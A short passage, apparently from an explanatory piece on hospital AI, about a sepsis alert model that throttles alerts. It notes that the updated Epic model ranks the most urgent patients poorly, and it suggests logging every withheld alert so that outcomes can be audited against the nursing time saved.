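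Throttling also depends on the AI's ability to tell minor alerts from serious ones. The updated Epic sepsis model was worst at ranking the most urgent patients, so it might hold back the wrong alerts during a surge of very sick people. Hospitals can check this without extra work for nurses if the software records every alert it holds back. The hospital could later count how many patients whose alerts were held back became seriously ill, and compare that number with the time nurses saved.
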